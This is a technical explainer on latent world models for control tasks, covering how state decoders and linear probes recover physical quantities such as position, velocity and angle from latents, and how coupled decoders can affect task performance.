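# Decoding Physical State from World-Model Latents: Interpretability and Task Performance

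## What a latent world model is, and why its state is hard to read

A latent world model is a learned simulator. It compresses what an agent observes into a vector of numbers, the latent, and predicts how that vector changes when the agent acts. The agent can use the model to try out actions before taking any in the world. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes an early version by Jürgen Schmidhuber that gave a controller an extra module, which learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Current versions control robots, play video games and forecast traffic for self-driving cars.

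The numbers in a latent have no labels or units. A latent recorded while a robot is moving may consist of 192 decimals, none of which is the robot's speed or the angle of its arm. A state decoder is a network, often a very small one, that estimates such quantities from the latent.

In a classic control problem, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The physical state consists of the four numbers that determine what happens next: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent receives camera images instead of these numbers. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) used a version of this task to test PlaNet, an early latent world model. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels in colour, or 12,288 numbers, and the cart could roll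 out of the camera's view.

An encoder turns the picture *o* at time *t* into a latent *z*. A predictor, also called the latent dynamics, takes that latent and an action *a* and computes the next latent:

*z*ₜ = enc(*o*ₜ),  *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Feeding the predictor its own output, with a new action each time, produces a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted future latents. A single frame shows the cart's position but not its velocity, so a model needs some record of earlier frames. PlaNet carries a recurrent memory from step to step. Other models give the predictor the latents of the last few frames, so the velocity may be encoded only across several latents together.

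At each step the agent receives a reward, which here is higher when the pole is closer to upright. The return is the total reward over an episode. Training often uses a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. One widely used model applies a discount factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Some tasks have a goal, usually given as a picture, instead of a reward. For these tasks, researchers report the success rate, which is the share of trials that end close enough to the goal.

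### How an agent uses the model

One way to use a world model is to train a policy, a network that picks actions, on the model's rollouts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) do this with DreamerV3 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The model starts from the latents of recorded experience and runs 16 steps forward. At each step the policy picks an action and a reward predictor estimates the reward, while another network, the critic, estimates the return after the rollout ends. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns. In the real environment, the policy acts on the current latent without looking ahead.

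The alternative is to search for a good sequence of actions at the moment of acting, usually with the cross-entropy method. For the cart, a candidate plan is a list of pushes. The method draws many plans at random from a bell curve, runs each through the predictor, and scores the final predicted state. It keeps the best few plans, refits the bell curve to them, and draws again. After some rounds, the mean of the curve is the plan. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, draw 300 plans per round, keep 30, and run 10 to 30 rounds depending on the task. They note that the method may settle on a plan that is not the best, and that it struggles when an action has many components.

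Prediction errors accumulate along a rollout, so the agent carries out only a short plan and then searches again from a new picture. This is called model predictive control. PlaNet searches again at every step, and Maes and colleagues' agent does so after 25 time steps. The score for each plan depends on the task. PlaNet adds up the predicted rewards, while a goal-reaching agent measures the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the latent of the goal picture.

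Both methods work entirely in the latent space, without producing an image of the future, an angle or a velocity between the camera input and the motor command. This makes the search fast enough to evaluate thousands of action sequences per step, as PlaNet does, but leaves a person with nothing readable to check when the cart behaves unexpectedly.

### What trains the latent

An untrained encoder produces useless vectors, and current models differ mainly in the signal that improves them.

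DreamerV3 learns its latent by training a decoder to reconstruct the camera image from it and two other networks to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Another part of the loss makes each latent predictable from what came before. Reconstruction favours whatever takes up many pixels, so training encourages the latent to encode the texture of the track as well as the tilt of the pole. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced the successor, Dreamer 4, which also trains its policy inside the world model, using only recorded data.

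Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use no picture decoder because they argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control. Their latents are instead trained to predict the next latent, the reward, and the value, which is the agent's expected return from that point on. This training does little to preserve a quantity that affects none of these predictions. In most of their tasks the encoder receives measurements instead of pictures, but it still converts them into a learned vector whose numbers are divided into groups that each sum to one. The agent plans with a close relative of the cross-entropy method that takes a weighted average of the sampled plans. It adds the predicted value at the end of each rollout so that a short plan accounts for later rewards.

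LeWorldModel learns from recorded pictures and actions, without reconstruction or reward. Its main loss is the error in predicting the next latent. With that loss alone, the encoder could map every picture to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but the latent useless. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Maes and colleagues add a regularizer, a second loss term that pushes the latents to spread out into an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution with the same width in every direction. Models that predict latents from latents without reconstruction are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

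In DINO-WM, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) use DINOv2, a general-purpose network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images. They freeze it as the encoder and train only a predictor on top. DINO-WM's latent is a 14 by 14 grid of image patches with 384 numbers for each, 75,264 in total, while LeWorldModel's latent has 192 numbers. Neither size is related to the four numbers that govern the cart.

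When the input comes from a camera, none of these four models has a position, velocity or angle as a training target. Any physical information in the latent is there because it helped with a different training target or because a pretrained network happened to keep it.

### Why the coordinates carry no physical meaning

A latent can hold the complete physical state without holding it in readable form. For any trained model and any invertible function *f* on its latents, we can build a second model whose encoder outputs *f*(*z*) where the first outputs *z*. The second model's predictor undoes *f*, applies the original predictor, and then applies *f* again. Its reward predictor and policy also undo *f* first. Given the same images, the two models predict the same rewards and choose the same actions, although their latents may have no numbers in common. If *f* is linear, the second model usually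 doesn't need to be larger, because each network starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can be changed to undo *f* as well.

A simplified example with two latent numbers and no pole can show this. Suppose model A's latent is (*p*, *v*), where *p* is the cart's position in metres and *v* is its velocity in metres per second. Model B's latent is (*u*, *w*), where *u* = *p* + *v* and *w* = *p* − *v*. Each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the action is an acceleration *k* that brings the cart back towards the middle of the track.

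| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent now | *p* = 0.5, *v* = 0.3 | *u* = 0.8, *w* = 0.2 |
| Policy | *k* = −2*p* − *v* | *k* = −1.5*u* − 0.5*w* |
| Action chosen | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Predictor, first number | *p* + 0.1*v* | 1.05*u* − 0.05*w* + 0.1*k* |
| Predictor, second number | *v* + 0.1*k* | 0.05*u* + 0.95*w* − 0.1*k* |
| Next latent | *p* = 0.53, *v* = 0.17 | *u* = 0.70, *w* = 0.36 |

The models behave identically, but only A's state can be read directly. Someone who sees *u* fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in model B cannot tell whether the cart moved back or slowed down. It actually moved forward 3 centimetres and slowed. A cart at 0.1 metres travelling at 0.7 metres per second would also have had *u* = 0.8. Since *u* adds metres to metres per second, it has no unit. No information is lost, though, because half the sum of *u* and *w* is the position and half their difference is the velocity.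 A state decoder for model B has to learn those two formulas.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum-and-difference mixture to show that mixing can leave prediction unaffected. It also shows that mixing can harm control. If one latent number combines the positions of a cup and a nearby knife, a robot controller that changes this number to move the cup may move the knife too.

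However, when a planner scores plans by distance between latents, as in LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, an invertible remapping of the latent can change which plan it picks. Suppose one plan leaves the cart 0.3 metres from the goal and at rest, and another leaves it exactly at the goal but moving at 0.2 metres per second. The second plan is closer in the coordinates (*p*, *v*), but the first is closer in the coordinates (*p*, 10*v*). The original and remapped models agree again only if the distance formula changes along with the networks. With a fixed formula, the safe remappings are those that keep distances in proportion, such as rotations. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a version of this. If the latent is a rotation of the true variables and rotations leave the cost unchanged, then planning in the latent gives the same best plan, at the same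 cost, as planning in the true variables.

Klindt and colleagues also give the most favourable result on what the latents of such a model can be. It concerns LeJEPA, the training recipe from which LeWorldModel takes its Gaussian regularizer. They show that in an idealised world, where independent variables follow a Gaussian distribution and drift at random around their averages, perfect training makes the latent equal to the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, so a linear decoder could read the state exactly. They also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, no other distribution gives this guarantee. The cart falls outside that class because its next position depends on its present velocity, whereas the theorem assumes that each variable evolves separately. For a real control task, the result is a reason to try a linear decoder first, but it does not guarantee that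 one will work.

Even in the ideal case, the rotation remains unknown. *SplitJEPA* (2026) explains that rotations preserve distances, covariances and the predictive structure, which are all that the training can respond to. DSReg finds the rotation by assuming that each true variable affects a different set of observed quantities. The correct rotation is then the one in which the observations depend on the latents most sparsely, and Zheng and colleagues prove that finding it separates the variables without labels. The recovered variables are still in an unknown order, with unknown signs and on a standardised scale. Someone has to work out, for example, that the third entry is the cart's position, that its sign is reversed, and how many metres one unit represents.

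### Two kinds of decoder and two ways to train them

A state decoder supplies those names and units. For the cart, it converts the latent into four numbers, in metres, radians and their rates of change. An observation decoder converts the same latent into a picture. A person may see at a glance from the picture that the latent no longer tracks the pole, but the picture doesn't show velocity, and someone must still measure the angle.

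*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines the two maps separately. It calls a model physically interpretable if some map takes its latents to the minimal set of physical variables, and if predicting the next latent and then decoding it gives the same answer as decoding the current latent and then applying the true physics. Model B meets this definition. Its next latent, (0.70, 0.36), decodes to 0.53 metres and 0.17 metres per second, the same values that the cart's equations give. A trained network that encodes the present accurately but predicts poorly can satisfy the first condition well and the second badly.

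It also matters whether a decoder's errors change the world model. A detached decoder does not change the model, either because the model has already been trained or because the decoder's corrections stop at the latent. DINO-WM's picture decoder is detached, and so are the small decoders, or probes, that Maes and colleagues fit to LeWorldModel to look for physical quantities. With a coupled decoder, the corrections continue into the encoder, the predictor or both. DreamerV3's picture decoder is coupled and is one of the main influences on the model's latents. The same decoder can be trained either way. For example, Zhou and colleagues also trained a variant of DINO-WM in which the picture loss reached the predictor.

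If a detached decoder reads the pole's angle accurately, this shows that the model's own training led it to encode the angle. With a coupled decoder, the encoding may instead result from the decoder's loss. A detached decoder also cannot affect the agent's return, provided that the agent does not act on its output, whereas a coupled one alters the latents on which the agent acts.

Adding a state decoder to a world model therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the latent contains the physical state. The remapping argument shows only that the coordinates are arbitrary, but an encoder may also have discarded a quantity, in which case no decoder can recover it. The second is whether decoding the state helps a person understand the agent, since a policy may not use a velocity that a decoder can easily recover. The third, which applies if the decoder is coupled, is whether it raises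 or lowers the agent's return or success rate.

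## Building a state decoder: targets, placement and gradients

A state decoder learns from pairs of latents and the true physical quantities at the same moments. Building one requires choosing which quantities it outputs, how large the network is, which latents it takes as input, and whether gradients from its loss also update the world model.

### Targets and labels

For the cart, the obvious targets are the four numbers of the physical state, but other systems need more. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) controls a racing drone using a Dreamer world model with a coupled state decoder. The decoder outputs the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rotation rates and propeller speeds. It also outputs properties of the drone itself, such as the tilt of its camera and the highest speed its motors can reach, which drops as the battery runs down. Position and velocity appear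 twice, once relative to the room and once relative to the next gate. The gate-relative values jump when the drone passes a gate, because the origin moves to the next one, but they show most directly whether the drone is about to fly through the gate or hit it.

Raw physical units are a poor choice for training a decoder. A decoder usually minimises the squared error summed over its outputs, so recording the cart's position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies that part of the error by a million. The usual remedy is to standardise each target by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) does this so that the weight on the decoding loss does not depend on the units. Reversing the calculation converts the decoder's output back to the metres or radians that people want to read. If the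 cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a standardised error of 0.1 is a readout error of 5 centimetres.

Labels are easiest to get in a simulator, which already computes the physical state. Verraest and colleagues train with exact simulator labels. In flight, the drone receives only a black-and-white mask of the gates, its measured rotation rates and its motor speeds, so the decoder has to estimate position and velocity rather than copy them from an input. The team leaves the gate mask out of the decoder's targets because the privileged state already contains the mask's information and decoding it would slow training considerably.

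Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own state, such as its joint angles or rotation. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) trains a DreamerV3 model for a quadrotor with a loss that reconstructs both the depth image and the proprioceptive state. The model also receives that state as an input, so the readout error can be low simply because the latent passes the readings through. A low error is therefore weaker evidence than in SkyDreamer that the model infers the state from the camera.

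Joint sensors don't measure the position of a cup on the table. As Hara and Suzuki point out, labels for objects around a real robot must come from motion capture, in which external cameras track the object, or from software that estimates its position. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) suggests using an object detector to draw a bounding box around each object, although the boxes in its own experiments came from simulators. These boxes are in pixels, and converting them to metres requires a calibrated camera and some knowledge of depth. GPS and radar give only a range of likely values, but that range can also serve as a label, as one of the designs below shows.

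Identical objects cause a different problem. Suppose two white balls are at 0.2 and 0.6 metres. The label could be (0.2, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.2), depending on which ball the simulator lists first, and nothing in the picture settles the order. A decoder that minimises squared error will then output (0.4, 0.4), which puts both balls where neither is. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a target that does not depend on the order. They write each box as a vector *b* of its centre, width and height, multiply it by a fixed matrix *W*, take cosines and sines, and add up the results over the objects:

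*y* = Σᵢ [cos(*W*ᵀ*b*ᵢ), sin(*W*ᵀ*b*ᵢ)]

With enough rows of cosines and sines, two different arrangements of boxes almost never give the same sum. The 18-number target works as a training signal, but a person cannot read a ball's position from it without solving for the boxes that produce the sum.

### Angles and velocities

Angles need care because they wrap around. Suppose the target is a number from 0 to 360 degrees, and the latent leaves it unclear whether an arm points at 10 or 350 degrees. These directions are only 20 degrees apart, but the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, 180 degrees, which is almost the opposite direction. Even without uncertainty, the decoder's output has to jump between 360 and 0 while the picture changes smoothly. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two angles just either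 side of zero, which are almost the same direction but differ numerically by almost a full turn.

Decoding the sine and cosine of the angle removes the jump from 360 to 0 degrees. At 10 and 350 degrees, the cosine is 0.985 and the sines are 0.174 and −0.174. Their average is a cosine of 0.985 and a sine of 0, which corresponds to 0 degrees. The two-argument arctangent converts the pair back into an angle. A decoder that cannot distinguish between very different angles outputs a sine and cosine whose squares add up to much less than one, so a low sum is a useful warning sign.

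Zhou, Yang and Barnes (2018) show in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that every encoding of three-dimensional orientation in four or fewer numbers has jumps, where nearby orientations get very different values. This includes roll, pitch and yaw, as well as quaternions, the four-number format that many robots record. Continuous encodings exist with five or six numbers. One six-number encoding uses the first two columns of the rotation matrix, which determine the third.

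Some simulators also count full turns, so the same pose can have labels a full turn apart. In the data that Hara and Suzuki used for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, 13.6% of the frames have joint angles beyond half a turn in either direction. A linear decoder that they trained on these labels had a median error of 0.53 radians, about 30 degrees, while the task tolerated 0.05 radians. Wrapping the angles into the range from −π to π would have given each pose one label, and using sines and cosines would also have removed the jump between −π and π. The plain angle works well for a pole that stays near upright, but not for a task that starts with the pole hanging straight down, because the jump is at that position.

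A single frame looks the same whether the cart is moving or standing still, so it does not show velocity. If the encoder sees only one frame at a time, as in LeWorldModel, the decoder has to read at least two successive latents. With a recurrent model such as DreamerV3, it can also read the memory. Velocity estimates are also more sensitive to small errors. If independent errors in two position estimates have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the error in the velocity computed from them has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres per second. A decoder that reads one frame may still appear to work if the recorded carts always moved towards the middle of the track, because it can then guess the direction from the position.

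### Linear or nonlinear

A linear decoder multiplies the latent by a matrix and adds a constant. It needs only 579 parameters to read a three-dimensional position from a 192-number latent. A linear decoder is enough when the physical quantity lies along some direction in the latent space, as the cart's position does in model B, the sum-and-difference model above. A small nonlinear network can also read quantities that the latent encodes along a curve.

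A coupled decoder can have too much capacity. Zhu and colleagues deliberately limited theirs to two layers, with a hidden width of 64. With slightly deeper decoders, they noticed that the encoder began to omit physical quantities again, which was the problem the decoder was supposed to solve. This is probably because a deep decoder can extract a quantity even when it is stored in a very tangled form, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to store it more plainly. Hara and Suzuki chose a linear decoder because their planner compares latents by straight-line distance, and they argue that a quantity must be linearly readable to affect that distance.

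A detached decoder does not influence the encoder, so enlarging the decoder usually just reduces readout error. But a low error then becomes harder to interpret, because a large enough decoder may compute a quantity that the latent contains only indirectly.

### Encoder outputs, predictor outputs or both

Predicted latents drift from those the encoder computes from real observations, so a decoder that works well on one kind may be inaccurate on the other.

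The cleanest way to train a detached decoder is on encoder outputs, with the same weights then applied to rollouts. Any extra error on the rollout then comes from the predictor's latents. Training on predictor outputs can hide such errors. If a predictor always places the cart 2 centimetres too far left, a decoder trained on its latents will learn to add the 2 centimetres back. The decoded position will be correct, but a planner that uses the latent directly will still work with the wrong one.

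With a coupled decoder, placement also determines which parts of the model the decoding loss can change. A loss on encoder outputs can change the encoder, while a loss on predictor outputs can change the predictor and, through its input latents, the encoder too. Hara and Suzuki apply the same linear decoder to both kinds of output, which forces both to encode the decoded quantity in the same way. They report that another method, PSG-JEPA, applies its decoder only to encoder outputs. Zhu and colleagues apply their loss to both encoder and predictor outputs, but update the decoder's weights only from encoder outputs because they expected inaccurate predictions to make training unstable.

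DreamerV3's loss keeps predicted and encoded latents close together, which helps one decoder work on both. *Flying on Imagination* uses this at deployment by decoding predicted latents and comparing the result with the real depth and state readings.

### The combined loss and the stopped gradient

Let θ stand for the weights of the encoder and predictor, and ψ for the weights of the decoder *D*. If *M* is the world model's own loss, *s* the vector of standardised physical targets and λ the weight on decoding, the combined loss is

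*L*(θ, ψ) = *M*(θ) + λ*E*(θ, ψ),  with *E* = average of ‖*D*(*z*ₜ) − *s*ₜ‖²

Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For the world model's weights, this is

∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*M*/∂θ + λ ∂*E*/∂θ

The last term makes the decoder coupled. It is not zero, because θ affects the latent, which affects the decoding error. A stop-gradient operation passes the latent to the decoder unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. This makes ∂*E*/∂θ zero, so the world model's update is the same as it would be without a decoder, whatever the value of λ. If runs with and without the decoder start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, their world models stay identical throughout training. An agent that collects its own data will collect the same data in both runs, because its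 policy is the same. The decoder still learns, because the stop-gradient does not affect ∂*E*/∂ψ.

Code can accidentally break this equivalence. Many training programs shrink all gradients together when their combined size exceeds a limit, so a large decoding error can reduce the world model's updates even though no gradient flows between them. Choosing the final model by the combined loss also lets the decoder influence the result. Using a separate optimiser for the decoder and selecting the model by *M* alone avoids both problems.

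If the encoder is frozen, as in DINO-WM, gradients from a coupled decoder can change only the predictor. Zhou and colleagues found that DINO-WM performed worse when the image reconstruction loss also trained the predictor than when that loss was left out.

### How a coupled decoder can cost performance

A small calculation shows how a coupled decoder can do harm although its labels are perfect. Suppose the world has two independent quantities, *x* with variance 1 and *y* with variance 4, and the task depends only on *x*. The latent is a single number,

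*z* = *x* cos *a* + *y* sin *a*

where training chooses the angle *a*. At *a* = 0 the latent equals *x*, and at 90 degrees it equals *y*. Let *u* = sin²*a*, the share of the mixture that goes to *y*. The variance of *z* is (1 − *u*) + 4*u* = 1 + 3*u*.

The task loss is the squared error of the best linear estimate of *x* from *z*. That estimate removes the square of the covariance between *x* and *z*, divided by the variance of *z*, from the variance of *x*:

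task loss = 1 − (1 − *u*)/(1 + 3*u*) = 4*u*/(1 + 3*u*)

The same calculation for *y* leaves an error of 4(1 − *u*)/(1 + 3*u*). The state decoder outputs both *x* and *y*, so the decoding loss is the sum of the two errors, 4/(1 + 3*u*). It falls steadily as more of *y* enters the latent, because *y* varies more and leaving it out costs more. The combined loss is

*L* = 4(*u* + λ)/(1 + 3*u*)

and its slope with respect to *u* is 4(1 − 3λ)/(1 + 3*u*)². The sign of the slope depends only on λ. Below λ = 1/3 the loss rises with *u*, so the best latent is *x* alone, and the decoder costs the task nothing. Above 1/3 the loss falls with *u*, and the best latent is *y* alone. At exactly 1/3 every mixture is equally good.

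| | *z* = *x* | Equal mixture | *z* = *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Decoding loss, raw targets | 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Combined loss, λ = 0.2 | **0.8** | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| Combined loss, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | **1.5** |
| Decoding loss, *y* target divided by 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined loss, λ = 0.5, *y* target divided by 2 | **0.5** | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Increasing λ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore raises the task loss from 0 to its maximum of 1. The decoder loss falls from 4 to 1, so someone who watched only the decoder might mistake this for progress.

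Dividing the *y* target by its standard deviation, 2, divides its squared error by 4. The decoding loss becomes (4*u* + 1 − *u*)/(1 + 3*u*), which is 1 for every *u*. Since the decoding loss no longer depends on which quantity the latent keeps, the task loss alone determines the choice, and the latent keeps *x* at any λ.

Standardising does not always protect the task, though. If the decoder's targets include a second copy of the standardised *y*, the slope again changes sign at λ = 1. Near-copies are common in practice, since a decoder may output the same position relative to two origins, as SkyDreamer's does. The threshold is also λ = 1 if the decoder outputs only the standardised *y* and not *x*.

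The example is extreme because the latent has a single number, and two numbers would hold both quantities without conflict. But Hara and Suzuki found a similar trade-off in a LeWorldModel with 192 numbers, on a task in which a robot arm stacks one cube on another. They trained one model with a coupled decoder for only the position of the robot's hand, then fitted new linear decoders to see what each latent contained. The median error for the hand fell from 3.15 to 0.14 centimetres. The error for the bottom cube, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 to 3.49 centimetres, and the share of frames in which it exceeded 4 centimetres rose from 3% to 43%. The error for the cube that the hand carries fell from 1.82 to 1.05 centimetres, presumably because that cube moves with the hand. Training with a coupled decoder for too few targets can therefore make other quantities harder to decode accurately.

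### Running the predictor on physical variables

Some designs build physical variables into the latent itself. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, replace the learned predictor with known equations of motion that contain unknown constants. For a cart and pole, these are their masses, the pole's length, and the force of a push. The predictor takes the action and two successive states, from which it can compute velocities. The design, called PIWM, aims to make both the variables and their changes over time physically meaningful.

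The supervision is weak because the model never receives the exact state. For each quantity, the training target is the average of 50 samples drawn from an interval whose centre is randomly offset from the true value. A parameter δ sets the width of this interval as a share of the quantity's full range. If the cart's track is 4 metres long and δ is 5%, the centre of the interval is up to 10 centimetres from the true position, and the samples fall within 10 centimetres of that centre.

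Mao and colleagues describe this as strictly weaker than training on noisy labels. The difference is small in their experiments because the average of 50 samples lies close to the moved centre. The target is therefore effectively the true value plus a bounded random error. These errors point in all directions and largely cancel over a big dataset. A real sensor that always reads 10 centimetres too far left would be a harder test.

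The designs differ in how they extract physical variables from the image. An intrinsic design uses one encoder, which produces a 64-dimensional latent. The training loss ties a fixed part of the latent to the physical labels and leaves the rest free for the visual detail needed to reconstruct the image. This design is coupled because one network serves both purposes. An extrinsic design first trains an encoder on reconstruction alone and freezes it. A second network, a small transformer, then converts the encoder's latent into physical variables. This network is a detached decoder with respect to the encoder, but the predictor runs on its output, so any decoding error enters the predictions.

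Each design has a continuous version and a quantized version, which replaces the encoder's vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512. This discards small visual variations but also loses some precision. In the intrinsic quantized version, each entry also has a fixed physical part, such as a particular position, and the model averages these parts over the entries it selects.

The tests covered the cart and pole, a simulated lunar lander and a small racing car, with 60,000 recorded trajectories for each. The extrinsic quantized version had the lowest and most stable error among the extrinsic models over 30-step predictions for the car. The intrinsic continuous version came close and sometimes did better. The models also recovered the true constants for the cart and lander with low relative error; the car's true constants are unknown.

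Mao and colleagues also passed each model's reconstructed pictures to a controller that they had trained beforehand, and measured how accurate its actions were:

| Design | Latent | Cart, exact labels | Cart, δ = 10% | Lander, exact labels | Lander, δ = 10% | Car error, exact labels | Car error, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Continuous | 98.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 87.1% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
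| Intrinsic | Quantized | 95.0% | 87.2% | 85.5% | 78.3% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Extrinsic | Continuous | 95.5% | 88.0% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Extrinsic | Quantized | 97.2% | 92.5% | 91.5% | 84.5% | 0.15 | 0.19 |

They conclude that interpretability reduces the controller's performance only minimally, and that the extrinsic quantized version offers the best balance. The results only partly support this. The intrinsic continuous version has the best result in every column, and noisier labels lower the accuracy of every version. The comparison includes no model without physical supervision, so it cannot show how much the supervision itself reduced performance. It also doesn't measure returns, and a lander that takes the wrong action 15% of the time may land safely or crash, depending on when the errors occur.

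### Reserving part of the latent

TC-WM, which Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, introduced, needs no equations of motion. It starts from the frozen DINOv2 features that DINO-WM also uses, adds the robot's proprioception as an input, and compresses both with a linear map. In the version for Lift, a task in which a robot arm picks up a cube, the result has 256 numbers after averaging over the image patches. Up to 64 of them form a block reserved for the robot's physical state, and the others are free to encode objects and background. The full loss has four parts:

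*L* = *L*(next latent) + *L*(next proprioception) + λ₁*L*(alignment) + λ₂*L*(feature reconstruction)

The alignment loss ties the reserved block to the physical state without decoding it into units. It is a contrastive loss: from a batch of recorded states, the correct one must match the block better than the others do. For a block *z* and its true state *s*, it is

−log [exp(sim(*z*, *s*)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*z*, *s*′)/τ)]

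where the sum runs over the candidate states *s*′, sim is the cosine similarity after each side has passed through a small network, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. On the latent side that network is linear, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, so training itself selects which latent numbers belong to the block.

The loss on the next proprioception is closer to that of an ordinary state decoder. A separate network takes the recent encoded latents and actions and predicts the next sensor readings. For the robot arm, these are 43 standardised numbers, including each joint's angle and its sine and cosine. Fu and colleagues predict the readings themselves rather than a learned encoding of them, because the encoding network could collapse to a constant and make the prediction trivial. Gradients from this loss reach the encoder but not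 the latent predictor, because the separate network does not use the predictor's output.

Fu and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the reserved block equals the true physical factors up to an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. One step of the proof relies on the limit as τ goes to zero. To check the alignment on Lift, they trained linear probes to predict proprioception from each part of the latent and measured R squared, the share of the variance that a probe explains. The reserved block scored 0.592, compared with 0.534 in a model trained without the alignment loss. The rest of the latent, which was meant to be free for other information, scored higher, at 0.680.

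They point out that the reserved block explains more than twice as much per number as the rest, which has three times as many numbers. Dividing R squared by the number of dimensions favours small blocks, though, because a probe gains less from each further number. The theorem allows a nonlinear relation between the physical factors and the sensor readings, so the reserved block's R squared of 0.592 does not contradict it. But a linear readout of the robot's state from the 64 reserved numbers would miss about 41% of the variance, and a linear readout from the other 192 would miss less.

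Proprioceptive supervision appears to help control. When Fu and colleagues removed the proprioceptive losses on Lift, the predicted images stayed about as good, but the success rate fell. Removing the DINOv2 feature reconstruction did more damage, because the latent collapsed and both image prediction and planning failed. Changing the size of the reserved block made a modest difference.

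## Testing whether the latent contains the physical state

Fu and colleagues' R squared of 0.592 is hard to judge without knowing the probe's error in degrees of joint angle and how the same probe would score on the output of a network with no training on robots. A probing test therefore needs to report errors in physical units and compare them with controls.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a latent as sufficient for the physical state if any two moments with the same latent also have the same state. If two different states share a latent, no decoder can tell them apart. Researchers can't compare every pair of states, so they fit a probe and measure its error. A low error supports sufficiency without proving it, since a few rare states may still share latents while barely affecting the average error.

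### The probing procedure

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up the pole on a cart, and moving Reacher's two-joint arm to a target. Their procedure is a good template:

1. Freeze the world model and record new episodes, saving the latent and the true physical state at every step. They recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each task.
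2. Assign 80% of the episodes to training the probes and 20% to testing them.
3. For each physical quantity, fit a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. Their nonlinear probe has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units.
4. Measure the error for each quantity on the test episodes, in centimetres, degrees or their rates of change.
5. Compare these errors with those of controls.
6. Repeat the test on several copies of the world model, each with different random starting weights. They trained four copies of each.

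Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring frames are almost identical. With frames 0.02 seconds apart, a cart moving at half a metre per second covers 1 centimetre between frames. If an experimenter picked 20% of the individual frames at random for testing, about 96% of the test frames would have an adjacent frame in the training set. A flexible probe could then score well by memorising the cart's position in that adjacent frame.

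The recorded episodes also need variety. If the pole is upright in all of them, the test can't measure how well the latent captures a falling pole. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random actions designed to reach many positions and speeds, then repeated the test on episodes from each model's own controller. Both times, errors were small for positions and larger for velocities.

For angles, they probe the sine and cosine separately and measure the error along the shorter arc between the predicted and true angles. For LeWorldModel with camera input, the nonlinear probe takes three successive latents.

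### Controls

The simplest control is a constant guess. In the cube-stacking task, Hara and Suzuki found that always guessing the same hand position gives a median error of 8.93 centimetres, so a probe with an error of 8 centimetres would have recovered almost no information about hand position from the latent.

A shuffled-target control serves nearly the same purpose. The experimenter pairs each input with the physical state from a randomly chosen other moment and trains a probe on the mismatched pairs. Since there is no real relation to learn, the probe ends up predicting nearly the same value for every input. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train one such control for each quantity and report every model's error as a percentage of the control's error. An error of 100% means that the latent is no more useful for predicting the quantity than no latent.

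These percentages make errors in different quantities comparable, but they don't show the absolute size of the error. In the cart episodes, a soft constraint kept the cart within about 85 centimetres of the centre. If the carts were evenly spread over that range, always guessing the middle would be off by about 42 centimetres on average. An error of 5% would then be about 2 centimetres, which may or may not be good enough, depending on the task.

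Neither control shows whether training improved the encoder. Suppose the camera picture is a single row of 100 pixels, with one bright pixel at the cart's position. An untrained encoder multiplies the row by a random matrix and outputs 192 numbers, so each cart position has its own random list of 192 numbers. Reading the position with a linear probe means solving 100 equations, one for each position, using 192 weights, so an exact solution almost certainly exists. If the training episodes cover all 100 positions, the probe will also be perfect on the test episodes, even though the encoder has learned nothing.

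Real pictures are more complicated, but an untrained network with hundreds of outputs can still preserve much of the information in them. An experimenter should therefore fit the same probes to the same encoder with its initial random weights, and attribute only the improvement over that baseline to training. Neither Maes and colleagues nor Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report this control, so their results show what the latents contain, but not how much of it is due to training.

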